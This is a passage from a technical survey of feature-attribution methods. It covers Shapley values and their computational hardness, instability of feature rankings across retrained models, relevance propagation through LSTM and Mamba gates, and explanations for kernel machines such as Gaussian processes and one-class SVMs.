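The theorem covers questions about how the output would change if the input moved away from x. These include which direction the output would move, what a rejected applicant should do to get a better score, and whether the model responds to a feature at all near x, which matters to someone looking for spurious features. In the flat model, for example, a high score for the number of cards does not show whether small changes in that number would affect the output.

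The theorem does not count against using the scores to divide up the difference between f(x) and f(r). How to divide it may be the right question for an insurance customer who wants the whole premium accounted for. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so scores can still be informative to someone who knows more about the model. For example, if the lender guarantees that more cards never lower the score, the applicant can rule out the falling model but still can't tell the rising model from the flat one.

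The theorem may not apply to methods that lack one of the two properties. The plain gradient is not complete, and it distinguishes the three models by their slopes of 1, 0 and −1. But it describes only very small changes, and a slope of zero at two cards would not rule out a steep fall at four. Conditional Shapley values can violate the linearity condition, because they credit a feature for what it reveals about other features. The gamma rule depends on the network's structure as well as the function it computes, so the theorem doesn't automatically cover it. Even if the theorem doesn't apply to these last two methods, that is no evidence that their scores answer the applicant's question.

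A simpler solution is to run the model again with one card and with three. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, and show that evaluating the model repeatedly can then work better than many complicated attribution methods. This takes very few evaluations for one feature. The number grows quickly if the user wants to test every combination of changes to many features, so scores may still help the user decide which changes to try.

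### Rankings and retraining

Users often rank features by their scores and treat the top one as the most important. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that three reasonable demands on such a ranking can be incompatible when features are correlated. They write φ_j(f) for the overall importance of feature j in model f, which can be the average size of its Shapley values over many inputs.

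A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever φ_j(f) > φ_k(f). It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that training might produce. Caraker and colleagues call it complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair. "Total" is a clearer name for this property, because "complete" can also mean that scores add up.

The theorem also assumes the Rashomon property, named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It requires that, for any two features j and k in the same correlated group, some model gives j more importance than k and another gives k more importance than j.

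Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and total. Because it is total, it places one of the two features above the other, say j above k. Because it is stable, it does so for every model, including the one in which k is more important. But a ranking faithful to that model must place k above j, so no ranking can meet all three demands. Caraker and colleagues checked this proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

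In the copied-feature example, interventional scores rank x1 first in the model f = x1 and x2 first in the equivalent model g = x2, so no total ranking is faithful to both. Conditional scores avoid this conflict when the features are perfectly correlated, because they tie the two features in both models. According to Caraker and colleagues, they do not avoid it when the features are imperfectly correlated and have equal causal effects.

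If swapping two features leaves the data distribution unchanged, equally good models can disagree about which feature is more important. Swapping the two inputs in any model that gives them unequal importance produces a new model with the same average error and the two importances exchanged. If training is equally likely to produce either order, two independently trained models disagree about which feature is more important with probability 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2.

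Correlation alone does not guarantee unstable rankings, although the paper's subtitle refers simply to collinearity. If the target depends strongly on x1, and x2 is only a rough indicator of x1, all accurate models may rank x1 first. How unstable the rankings are also depends on the kind of model. For boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues derive an importance ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the feature that training happens to pick first and another feature with correlation ρ to it. At ρ = 0.9 the formula gives 5.26, but they measured split-count ratios of 1.99 for single-split trees and 1.30 for trees of depth three. They describe such formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions. Independently of the formula, they found evidence that the problem is common, with unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

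Explaining one prediction from one finished model is a different task. With the model fixed, the ranking need not be stable across models, and sorting the features by their scores gives a faithful ranking apart from ties. The proof would work for a single input as well as for average importance, since it uses only the order of the scores. At the input (1, 1), for example, the models f = x1 and g = x2 rank the copied features in opposite orders. But a bank that rejected an applicant used one particular model, and an explanation of that decision does not become false because another training run would have produced a different model.

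The theorem is relevant when someone treats the ranking as a fact about the world or expects it to hold after the model is retrained. A scientist who concludes from one model that income matters more than debt is making a claim about all good models, and so is an auditor who expects next year's model to rely on the same features. For these uses, Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the importances over many trained models, and report that 25 models are enough to bring the rate of reversals below 1%. Features that play the same role in the data then come out tied, so the method does not produce a total ranking. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, and may not describe any individual model correctly.

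### When exact Shapley values are out of reach

Computing Shapley values from their definition involves 2^d sets of features, where d is the number of features. Some models allow shortcuts that run in polynomial time (the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). For other models the problem is hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give one for famous problems that hardly anyone expects to have one.

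Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, show that when the features are independent, computing Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to polynomial factors. One direction follows from completeness. The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output, so subtracting their sum from f(x) gives the average.

For the other direction, note that the weights in the Shapley formula depend only on the size of a set. It is therefore enough to know V_k, the sum of v(S) over all sets of k features. To find these sums without listing the sets, let each feature keep its value in x with probability z/(1 + z), and otherwise draw it from its usual distribution. A particular set of k features is then the one that keeps its values with probability z^k/(1 + z)^d, so the average output is

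(V_0 + z V_1 + z² V_2 + … + z^d V_d) / (1 + z)^d

This is an average over independent features, which by assumption is easy to compute. Repeating the calculation for d + 1 values of z gives d + 1 linear equations, and solving them gives all the sums. Scoring feature i requires running this procedure on the other features twice, once with i known and once with i unknown.

In the example network, let zero be the usual value of both inputs. The output is 2 if both inputs keep their values, which happens with probability z²/(1 + z)², and 0 otherwise. The average output multiplied by (1 + z)² is 2z², so V_0 and V_1 are 0 and V_2 is 2. These are the values that gave the Shapley scores (1, 1).

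Exact Shapley values are easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees, and forests that add up or average their trees, because the average outputs of these models are easy to compute. Both are hard to compute for logistic regression and networks with sigmoid units, even if every input is equally likely. This is surprising for logistic regression, which only passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. The problem becomes trivial if a user explains the weighted sum instead of the probability, because the weighted sum is a linear model.

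Conditional values are much harder to compute when features are dependent. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing them can be hard even for a model that just returns one of its inputs. This remains true when the distribution consists of the rows of a dataset, although the average output can then be computed in a single pass through the data. The interventional score for the same model is trivial to compute because the returned input gets all the credit.

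Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compare the value functions systematically:

| Model | Fixed reference point | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, tree ensembles for regression, weighted automata | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time if features are independent, otherwise hard in general |
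| Tree ensembles that classify by voting | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Networks with sigmoid units | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Recurrent networks with rectifier units | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The interventional results for the models in the top row hold even if the data come from a hidden Markov model, which can represent many kinds of dependence between features. This gives interventional values a practical advantage over conditional ones, but it doesn't help decide which are right for the user's question.

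Linearity helps with forests that average their trees but not with forests that vote, because a vote applies a threshold to the total. Marzouk and colleagues use this threshold to encode logical puzzles. They build one tree for each condition in a puzzle, then add enough always-"no" trees that the forest outputs "yes" only if every condition holds. No tree can vote "yes" unless one extra feature is present, and that feature's Shapley value is positive exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

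Sequence models show a similar contrast in how hard Shapley values are to compute. A weighted automaton reads a sequence and multiplies its internal state by a matrix for each symbol, with no nonlinear units. Computing its interventional Shapley values takes polynomial time. Adding rectifier units and a final yes-or-no threshold makes the problem hard, even with a single reference sequence.

The proof uses weighted voting. Suppose each member of a council has a number of votes, and a motion passes if the total reaches a quota. With votes of 4, 4 and 1 and a quota of 8, the member with one vote never affects the result. For large councils, it is hard to decide whether a given member can ever affect the result. A recurrent network can add up the votes as it reads a sequence containing a 1 for each member who is present and a 0 for each who is absent. Adding a member's votes never makes a motion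 fail, so a member's Shapley value is positive if they can ever affect the result and zero otherwise.

These results concern exact values in the worst case. A model with 15 features needs only 32,768 evaluations with a fixed reference point, and sampling can produce estimates for larger models. But the axioms that justify Shapley values apply to the exact scores. A sampled estimate can give a small non-zero score to a feature that the model ignores. The voting construction shows that no fast general method for these recurrent networks is likely to distinguish such a feature from one that matters only in rare combinations.

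## Explaining LSTMs and other gated networks

Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for most recurrent networks, so people mainly explain LSTMs with occlusion, gradients or LRP. The propagation rules that work for rectifier networks do not carry over directly, because an LSTM not only adds up weighted inputs, as a rectifier unit does, but also multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Any method that passes scores back through the network must therefore divide the credit for a product between its two factors.

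### Inside an LSTM

At each step t, an LSTM takes in the current input x_t, such as a list of numbers that represents a word, and its own previous output y_(t−1). It then computes:

z_t = tanh(W_z x_t + U_z y_(t−1) + b_z), the signal

i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i y_(t−1) + b_i), the input gate

f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f y_(t−1) + b_f), the forget gate

o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o y_(t−1) + b_o), the output gate

c_t = i_t ⊙ z_t + f_t ⊙ c_(t−1), the memory

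y_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t), the output

Each W and U is a table of weights, and each b is a list of biases. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh into the range from −1 to 1. The input gate sets how much of the new signal enters the memory, the forget gate sets how much of the old memory stays, and the output gate sets how much of the memory appears in the output.

Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, reduce these equations to three operations. Their co-authors include Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's two inventors, and three of the inventors of LRP. The operations are:

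- linear maps, the weighted sums z_s (for a signal) and z_g (for a gate) inside the brackets
- gated products, tanh(z_s) × σ(z_g)
- accumulation, in which the new memory is the forget gate times the old memory, plus a gated product

The epsilon rule already handles the weighted sums, and accumulation is a sum too. Only the products need a new rule.

### Who gets the credit for a product

Researchers have tried four rules. In this table, g is the value of the gate, s is the value of the signal, and the last column divides a score of 1 when g = 0.9 and s = −0.6:

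| Rule | Gate's share | Signal's share | Example (gate, signal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| Proportional | g / (g + s) | s / (g + s) | (3, −2) |
| Absolute | \|g\| / (\|g\| + \|s\|) | \|s\| / (\|g\| + \|s\|) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Half | 1/2 | 1/2 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The proportional rule uses LRP's formula for sums, although the LSTM multiplies the gate and the signal. When the two have opposite signs and similar sizes, their sum is close to zero and the shares become huge, even though the LSTM never computes that sum. The half rule has better theoretical support. If a missing factor counts as zero, the product is zero whichever factor is missing, so the Shapley value gives each factor half. But a gate doesn't fall to zero when its inputs do, because σ(0) = 0.5.

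The case for signal-take-all starts from the purpose of the gates, which is to control the flow of information without being information themselves. Arras and colleagues also derive the rule from deep Taylor decomposition (DTD). They model the score of the product as

R ≈ c × σ(z_g) × tanh(z_s)

with c held constant, and look for a reference point where this is zero. Since σ is never zero, z_s has to be. The nearest such point to the actual values is (z_g, 0), and the first-order Taylor terms there are:

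gate: c × σ′(z_g) × tanh(0) × (z_g − z_g) = 0

signal: c × σ(z_g) × tanh′(0) × (z_s − 0) = c × σ(z_g) × z_s

The gate's term contains tanh(0), so it is zero at every reference point, not only at the nearest one. This result is therefore firmer than the usual DTD derivation, where the rule depends on the choice of reference point. The signal's term matches the score less well, because it contains z_s instead of tanh(z_s). At z_s = 2, tanh(z_s) is only 0.96, so the Taylor term is about twice the score. Despite this mismatch, signal-take-all passes on exactly the score of the product. The Taylor term would equal the score if the LSTM used an active rectifier, or no squeezing function, in place of tanh.

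Once the gates get no credit, the scores of earlier steps follow from the accumulation. Each step back multiplies the old memory's share by one more forget gate:

score of the signal T steps ago = (product of the T forget gates since then) × (gated product at that step) × constant

If every forget gate is 0.9, a signal from ten steps ago gets 0.9^10, or 35%, of the credit an equal signal would get now. At 0.99 it gets 90%. These percentages match how much of the signal the memory has kept, so the shrinkage is not a flaw in the explanation. However, the formula leaves out the route by which earlier outputs feed later signals.

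### Contextual decomposition

LRP works backwards from the output. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, instead divide the LSTM's calculation on the way forward. Their method, contextual decomposition, takes a word or phrase and splits the memory and the output at every step into two parts:

c_t = β^c_t + γ^c_t and y_t = β_t + γ_t

The β parts come from the phrase alone, and the γ parts from anything that involves other words. Multiplying the final β by the output layer's weights gives the phrase's score.

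To split a product this way, one must first write each gate and signal as a sum. Contextual decomposition gives every term inside a tanh or σ its average effect over the orders in which the terms could arrive, as the Shapley value does. For two terms,

share of y1 = ½ [tanh(y1) − tanh(0)] + ½ [tanh(y1 + y2) − tanh(y2)]

If y1 = 2 and y2 = −1, the shares are 1.24 and −0.48, which add up to tanh(1) = 0.76. The method then expands the product of the gate and the signal. If the gate is the sum of 0.3 from the phrase and 0.4 from other words, and the signal is the sum of 0.5 from the phrase and −0.2 from other words, the product is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The phrase receives 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The remaining 0.06 goes to γ and includes both terms that multiply a contribution from the phrase by one from its context. The method does not split the output gate, because doing so did not improve the results.

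Murdoch and colleagues tested contextual decomposition on reviews of films and businesses. In "used to be my favorite", it scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while four other methods gave "favorite" a neutral or negative score. They also collected film reviews containing a long phrase whose sentiment was the opposite of the whole review's, and measured on a scale from 0 to 1 how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, gradient times input 0.61, occlusion 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33.

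A method scores well on these tests by finding what a phrase means by itself. "Favorite" is a positive word, but after "used to be" it may well have pushed this prediction down. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) make the same objection in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, because the human phrase labels ignore the rest of the sentence. The split also only approximates a phrase's effect, according to *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), and the choice of where to put the interactions adds further error.

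### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arras and colleagues wanted tasks in which the right scores are known. Each input is a sequence of numbers, two of which sit in a separate channel that marks them as relevant. The LSTM must add these two in one task and subtract the second from the first in the other, ignoring the rest. One memory cell is enough, so the network has 17 parameters. For each task they trained 50 such LSTMs on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and explained their outputs on sequences of 13 or 14 steps, where the errors were still tiny.

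A correct attribution gives the first number a score that rises in step with its value, a correlation of 100%. The second number should have a correlation of 100% in addition and −100% in subtraction, and all other steps should score zero. The table gives averages over the 50 networks, in per cent:

| Method | Addition: correlation for first, second number | Addition: share of scores on the two numbers | Subtraction: correlation for first, second number | Subtraction: share of scores on the two numbers |
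|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 99.995, 99.995 | 99.95 | 98.5, −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Gradient times input | 99.96, 99.95 | 99.7 | 97.9, −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.997, 99.997 | 99.9 | −25.9, −50.0 | 49.4 |
| Occlusion | 99.99, 99.99 | 99.8 | 99.0, −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Half | 29.0, 51.5 | 54.1 | 7.7, −28.9 | 42.3 |
| Absolute | 7.0, 12.4 | 18.0 | 1.2, −23.0 | 15.1 |
| Proportional | 0.8, 10.1 | 18.1 | 3.1, −8.4 | 15.0 |

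Spreading the scores evenly over 13 or 14 steps would put about 15% on the two numbers, so the proportional and absolute rules hardly do better.

Addition is easier than subtraction because the order of the numbers doesn't matter. To subtract, the LSTM must use its gates to track which number came first, and occlusion and contextual decomposition both fail on this task. Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion fails because the training data had no sequences with only one relevant number, so the network's output for them means little. They suspect that contextual decomposition fails because the gates saturate, and a sum of separate terms describes saturated gates badly.

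This test is easy to pass. Gradient times input also passed, although it is less reliable on larger networks. Signal-take-all did worse when the LSTMs had more memory cells, possibly because the gates then also stored the values of the numbers.

### Deleting words and finding subjects

The same authors turned to a larger LSTM that sorts film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. It gets 46.3% of full sentences right. From 1,849 test sentences of at least ten words, they deleted up to three words each. If the LSTM had classified a sentence correctly, they deleted the words with the highest scores for the true class first, which should lower the accuracy. If it had been wrong, they started with the lowest scores, which should raise it. They set the effect of random deletion to 0 and the effect of deletion by occlusion, measured on the class probability, to 100:

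| Method | Correct sentences, highest scores first | Wrong sentences, lowest scores first |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, measured on the class score | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Proportional | 15 | 11 |
| Absolute | −1 | −1 |
| Half | −3 | 3 |

Occlusion has an advantage in this test, because it scores a word by removing it and the test also removes words. Signal-take-all still nearly matches it in the first column with a single backward pass, while occlusion runs the network once for every word. Of the four gate rules, only signal-take-all works well in both this test and the arithmetic test.

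LRP's inventors co-wrote both papers, but Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) provide outside support in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. Their LSTM reads the beginning of a sentence and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "the link provided by the editor above", the verb must agree with "link", not the nearer noun "editor". An explanation of a correct prediction counts as a hit if the word it scores highest is the subject.

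On the LSTM, LRP with signal-take-all, one-word occlusion and an older way of dividing up the memory each had a hit rate of 86%. DeepLIFT, with the same treatment of gates, had 85%, integrated gradients 78% and gradient times input 73%. Always choosing the last word before the verb would score 66%. Poerner and colleagues' own method, a version of LIME that samples short stretches of text, reached only 67%, because a stretch of at most six words often misses the link between subject and verb. It did best in their other test, which joined sentences from different newsgroup posts and checked whether the top word came from a post on the predicted topic. On an LSTM, it scored 83% there, compared with 79% for LRP and 60% for integrated gradients.

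Ancona and colleagues had earlier found that LRP performed worse than occlusion and gradient methods on an LSTM. They used the ordinary gradient to pass scores through the products, which counts each product twice, so their result is weak evidence about LRP with a rule that preserves the total score.

### When a gate carries the information

Signal-take-all assumes that gates hold no information of their own. Arras and colleagues give a counterexample from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward. An agent moves along a line where it can find a Moneybag and coins. Coins count only if the agent already has the Moneybag, and the reward comes at the end. An LSTM learns to predict the reward from the list of events, and the explanation should show which events earned the reward.

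The LSTM solved this by storing the Moneybag in memory and using that memory to open the input gate of a coin counter. The coins are the signal, and the Moneybag acts only through the gate. Signal-take-all gave all the credit to the coins. The proportional and half rules credited the Moneybag and the moves that led to it, although a little of the score remained in the gate at the first step.

The reward requires both the Moneybag and the coins, just as a pair in the shoe shop requires both shoes. An explanation that leaves out the Moneybag is useless to an agent that must learn what to do. The evidence is a few illustrated sequences, but the failure follows from the rule and doesn't depend on the sample.

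This LSTM was not a standard one. Arras and colleagues had redesigned it to make explanations easier, and they describe three versions:

- In the first, the forget gate is always 1, so early steps lose no credit. The signal is always positive, so contributions to the memory cannot cancel. External input reaches the cell only through the signal, while the gates see only the outputs of memory cells. Negative biases keep the memory from growing steadily.
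- The second also drops the output gate, which could otherwise hide a contribution and reveal it much later. The Moneybag experiment used this version.
- The third has no gates at all. Its memory is a plain sum with one term per step, so dividing it among the steps is trivial.

The DTD argument for signal-take-all no longer holds with a positive signal, because σ(z_s) is never zero. The Moneybag result therefore doesn't contradict the tests on standard LSTMs. It shows that the right rule depends on how the network has learned to use its gates, which a user rarely knows in advance.

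Arras and colleagues expect their simplified LSTMs to solve the same problems if given more memory cells, but they did not establish this. It can't be true in general for the version without gates. A plain sum is the same in any order, so unless the inputs include their positions, this version's final memory does not depend on which of two numbers came first, and it could not solve the subtraction task.

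Some applied work does not address gates. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025), which predicts when machines will fail, divides an LSTM's score in proportion to the absolute values of its input weights. It calls this LRP-0, but the shares do not depend on the input values or the gates, so they are the same for every prediction. By contrast, *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) computes shares inside each LSTM cell, then combines them into scores for whole paths through the network.

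### State-space models

Mamba, introduced in 2023, is the best known of the newer recurrent networks that compete with transformers on long texts. Its core is a selective state-space model:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

The network computes A_t, B_t and C_t from the input, so they work much like an LSTM's forget, input and output gates. Each block then multiplies the result by another gate, which also depends on the input.

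Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, adapt LRP to this design. They treat A_t, B_t and C_t as constants, which is the same as signal-take-all, and use the half rule for the gate at the end of the block. To measure faithfulness on a film-review task, they compared how fast the output falls when the most relevant words are removed first with how fast it falls when the least relevant are removed first. The half rule scored 1.978, and giving the gate no relevance scored 1.577. On images, the scores were 4.715 and 3.592.

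This reverses the LSTM result, and the type of gate may explain why. An LSTM's gate lies between 0 and 1 and never reaches zero. The gate at the end of a Mamba block is z × σ(z), which is zero at z = 0 and can grow without limit, so it behaves more like a second signal. Either factor can then make the product zero, and DTD no longer favours one of them.

On the image network, MambaLRP scored 4.715, compared with 2.676 for the best rival designed for Mamba and 1.217 for integrated gradients. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose the best of eight combinations of LRP rules by the same score, which favours their method. But the worst combination still scored 4.196, so the choice doesn't account for the lead.

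MambaLRP did less well in a test by other researchers. Pitorro and Treviso (2025) trained Mamba to copy sequences, so that the source of every copied symbol is known. MambaLRP scored 0.40 at telling true sources from other positions, where random scores would give 0.5. Their own method, LaTIM, scored 0.85 to 0.88, and two older methods that read Mamba as a form of attention scored 0.83 and 0.84. MambaLRP did about as well as the older methods on the share of true sources found among the top-ranked positions, with 0.20 against 0.19 and 0.22. The task is to identify which input fed which output, which suits LaTIM better than a method for explaining a class score.

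LaTIM unrolls the recurrence, so that each output becomes a sum over earlier inputs:

y_i = sum over j up to i of C_i × (A_i × … × A_(j+1)) × B_j × x_j

The product of A's plays the same role as the LSTM's forget gates. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) rewrites Mamba and two other recurrent designs, Griffin and RWKV, in a similar way. The sum is not exact for a whole Mamba block, because a nonlinear function mixes neighbouring inputs before the recurrence. Pitorro and Treviso either accept an approximation or retrain the model without that function, which again changes the network in order to explain it. Both options treat the factors in front of x_j as fixed, so an input gets no credit for changing them.

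Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, object to exactly this. They explain the difference between the output for an image and the output for a reference image, and they let the gate-like quantities share in it. For a product of a gate g and a signal s with reference values g0 and s0, the scores are:

gate: s0 (g − g0) + ½ (g − g0)(s − s0)

signal: g0 (s − s0) + ½ (g − g0)(s − s0)

These are the Shapley values of the two factors. In the earlier example, where g = 0.9 and s = −0.6, with reference values of 0.5 and 0, the gate gets −0.12 and the signal −0.42, which add up to the product of −0.54.

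The formula also shows that the two disputed gate rules, signal-take-all and the half rule, correspond to different references. If the gate has the same value in the reference and the signal's reference value is zero, the signal receives all the credit. If both reference values are zero, the gate and the signal each receive half. In the Moneybag task, the gate would stay closed in a reference episode without the Moneybag, so opening it would receive credit.

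Mamba's input step multiplies three quantities that depend on the input. Dividing credit for the product between two factors at a time gives different results depending on how the factors are grouped, which is also a known problem in attention layers. Kakati and Puhan divide the credit among all three factors at once. Each factor gets the effect of its own change, each pair splits its joint effect equally, and all three share the remainder.

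MambaLIFT was tested on VMamba, an image network that scans a picture in four directions. Its scores added up to the intended difference almost perfectly, but a version with a deliberate programming error passed the same check, so a correct total doesn't prove that the calculation is right. On 1,000 new images, MambaLIFT was more faithful than MambaLRP when the test replaced pixels with an average colour. When the test blurred them instead, the advantage disappeared. By the study's criterion, MambaLIFT was then no worse than MambaLRP on the smaller network and equivalent to it on the larger one. Giving credit to the gates has a clear rationale, but its practical benefit is still uncertain.

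Research on these networks is young. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) finds few thorough studies of explanation methods for Mamba, and *READ* (2026) only recently extended attribution through the selective scan to video. xLSTM, a redesign of the LSTM that Hochreiter's group published in 2024, raises a further problem. Some of its memory cells use exponential input gates and divide the memory by a running total of the gate values. An exponential is never zero, so the DTD argument for signal-take-all still applies to each product. But opening the gate at one step also shrinks the contributions of all the other steps, because it increases the total they are divided by. A rule that gives gates no credit misses this effect.

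## Explaining kernel machines

An LSTM at least consists of layers, so LRP needed only a new rule for its products. A kernel machine has no layers to pass a score through. It compares the input with the training points u_1 to u_n and adds up the similarities:

f(x) = α_1 k(x, u_1) + … + α_n k(x, u_n) + b

The kernel k is a fixed measure of similarity. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − u‖²), where ‖x − u‖² is the squared distance between the two points. It equals 1 if they coincide and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. Training determines the weights α and the constant b, and different kernel machines do this in different ways:

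- A support vector machine (SVM) gives most training points a weight of zero. The points that keep a weight are its support vectors, and the sign of f decides the class.
- Kernel ridge regression solves (K + λI)α = y, where K is the table of similarities between training points, I is the identity matrix, y lists the correct outputs, and a larger λ keeps the weights smaller.
- Gaussian process regression leads to the same weights if its prior mean is zero and λ is the variance of the noise in the data. It also gives a variance for each prediction.

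A linear model's weights lead directly to an attribution because there is one per feature, whereas a kernel machine has one weight per training point. Each training point's similarity to a new input depends on all the features at once. If the training points are patients, a large weight α_5 means that the fifth patient matters, but it doesn't show whether the new patient resembles them in age or in blood pressure.

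Some kernels have a separate length scale for each feature, and a long scale means that differences in that feature hardly matter. But Chau, Hu and colleagues (2021) point out in *RKHS-SHAP* that these scales are the same for every prediction and are hard to compare between binary and continuous features.

Occlusion and Kernel SHAP work on any model, including kernel machines, because they only need the model's outputs. (The "kernel" in Kernel SHAP refers to its regression weights, not to kernel machines.) Other methods use the formula for f.

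### Gradients of a class probability

The Gaussian kernel is smooth, so the slope of f has a simple form:

slope along feature j = 2γ × sum over i of α_i k(x, u_i) (u_ij − x_j)

Training points with positive weights pull the gradient towards themselves, and those with negative weights push it away. Distant points have almost no influence because their similarity to x is close to zero.

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) uses the gradient of the predicted class probability as an explanation. A Gaussian process classifier provides this probability directly, but an SVM does not, and the gradient of its raw output can mislead. Far from the data, all similarities approach zero, so the output approaches b. A point on the outer side of the positive cluster can then seem to become more positive by moving towards the negative cluster.

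To avoid this, Baehrens and colleagues approximate the SVM with a simpler classifier. This classifier's probability for a class is the total similarity of x to the training points that the SVM puts in that class, divided by the total similarity of x to all training points. They choose the kernel width that best reproduces the SVM's labels. For an SVM that separates handwritten twos from eights, the two classifiers' labels differed on only 2% of the test images. But the explanation depends only on the SVM's labels, so two SVMs that always give the same labels get the same explanation even if their scores differ.

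In their largest test, they predicted whether a chemical causes mutations. They trained a Gaussian process classifier on 2,000 compounds, described by counts of 142 molecular substructures, and explained its predictions for 4,512 others. Chemists already knew that ten of these substructures were toxic and five were detoxifying. Nine of the ten toxic substructures had mostly positive slopes, and all five detoxifying ones had negative slopes. The exception occurred in very few compounds.

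The explanations also showed that a feature's effect can depend on the type of compound, which a single ranking of features would not show. Epoxides, one of the toxic groups, had positive slopes in almost all non-steroids that contained them but slightly negative slopes in almost all steroids. Toxicologists had reported in 1983 that epoxides do not make steroids mutagenic.

These scores are sensitivities, so they can miss a feature that matters. If a class forms a cluster between two clusters of another class, its probability peaks at the cluster's centre, where the gradient is zero even though moving left or right would change the label. Baehrens and colleagues suggest using second derivatives in this case, which show which feature matters but not in which direction. If the probability is flat around the point, second derivatives don't help either.

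### Attributions with error bars

Integrated gradients (IG) turns these slopes into contributions. For a Gaussian process, it can also show how certain each contribution is. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions that fit the training data. Each function gives its own contributions, so each contribution has a distribution too.

Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024), in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, introduce the idea with a linear model whose weights are uncertain. The score of feature i is w_i (x_i − r_i), where r_i is the feature's reference value, so the score's standard deviation is the standard deviation of w_i multiplied by |x_i − r_i|. If a weight is estimated at 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the feature is 3 above its reference value, the score is 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5.

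They prove that the same approach works for Gaussian processes with a sufficiently smooth kernel. IG is a linear operation, and linear operations on a Gaussian process produce another Gaussian process. With a prior mean of zero, the average score is the weighted sum of the scores for the individual kernel functions:

average IG_i = sum over n of α_n × [IG_i of k(·, u_n)]

For the Gaussian kernel, Butler and colleagues solve the integrals exactly, without dividing the path into steps. They report that the exact formulas are more accurate and require less computation than the usual approximations.

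A feature at its reference value always has a score of exactly zero and an error bar of zero, even when the data contain little information about it. The error bars cover only uncertainty about the function, given the kernel and the reference point. A different reference point can change the scores by far more than their standard deviations.

*Gradient-Based Explanations for Gaussian Process Regression and Classification Models* (Seitz, 2022) also covers classification. The theorem does not apply to the predicted probability there, because mapping a Gaussian quantity into the range from 0 to 1 makes it non-Gaussian.

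### Rewriting an outlier detector as a network

LRP needs a model with layers, and some kernel machines can be rewritten as layered networks by rearranging their formula. This method, called neuralization, gives a network with exactly the same output and requires no retraining. In *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018) applied it to the one-class SVM, which learns from ordinary examples and then detects unusual ones.

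A one-class SVM computes

g(x) = sum over j of α_j exp(−γ‖x − u_j‖²)

with positive weights. The result is large for typical inputs and close to zero for unusual ones. It is a poor measure of how unusual an input is, though, because it barely distinguishes a distant point from one ten times as far away. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore explain o(x) = −log g(x), which keeps growing with distance. Moving each weight inside the exponential gives two layers:

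h_j = γ‖x − u_j‖² − log α_j

o = −log [sum over j of exp(−h_j)]

The first layer measures the distance h_j to each support vector, adjusted for that vector's weight. The second layer takes a soft minimum of these distances, which is close to the smallest h_j if one is much smaller than the rest and somewhat below it if several are similar. An input is therefore an outlier only if it is far from every support vector.

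LRP runs backwards through these two layers. Subtracting the same number from every h_j lowers the soft minimum by that number, so subtracting o from each of them gives a reference point with an output of zero. A Taylor expansion there gives support vector j the share

R_j = [exp(−h_j) / (sum of exp(−h) over all support vectors)] × o

Most of the score goes to the nearest support vectors. The method then applies integrated gradients (IG) from each support vector u_j to the input x, which divides that vector's share of the score, R_j, among the features in proportion to their squared differences, (x_i − u_ji)². Any part of R_j that doesn't depend on the distance between x and u_j remains unassigned, so completeness can fail.

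For example, suppose that the support vectors are (0, 0) and (0, 2), each with a weight of 1/2, that γ = 1, and that the input is (2, 1). Both squared distances are 4 + 1 = 5, so g is e^−5 and the outlier score is 5. Each support vector gets 2.5 of this score, of which 2 goes to x1 and 0.5 to x2, for totals of (4, 1). The gradient of the outlier score is (4, 0), because x2 lies midway between the support vectors and their contributions to the x2 derivative cancel. Sensitivity analysis would therefore assign x2 no relevance, even though x2 = 1 differs from its value in both support vectors.

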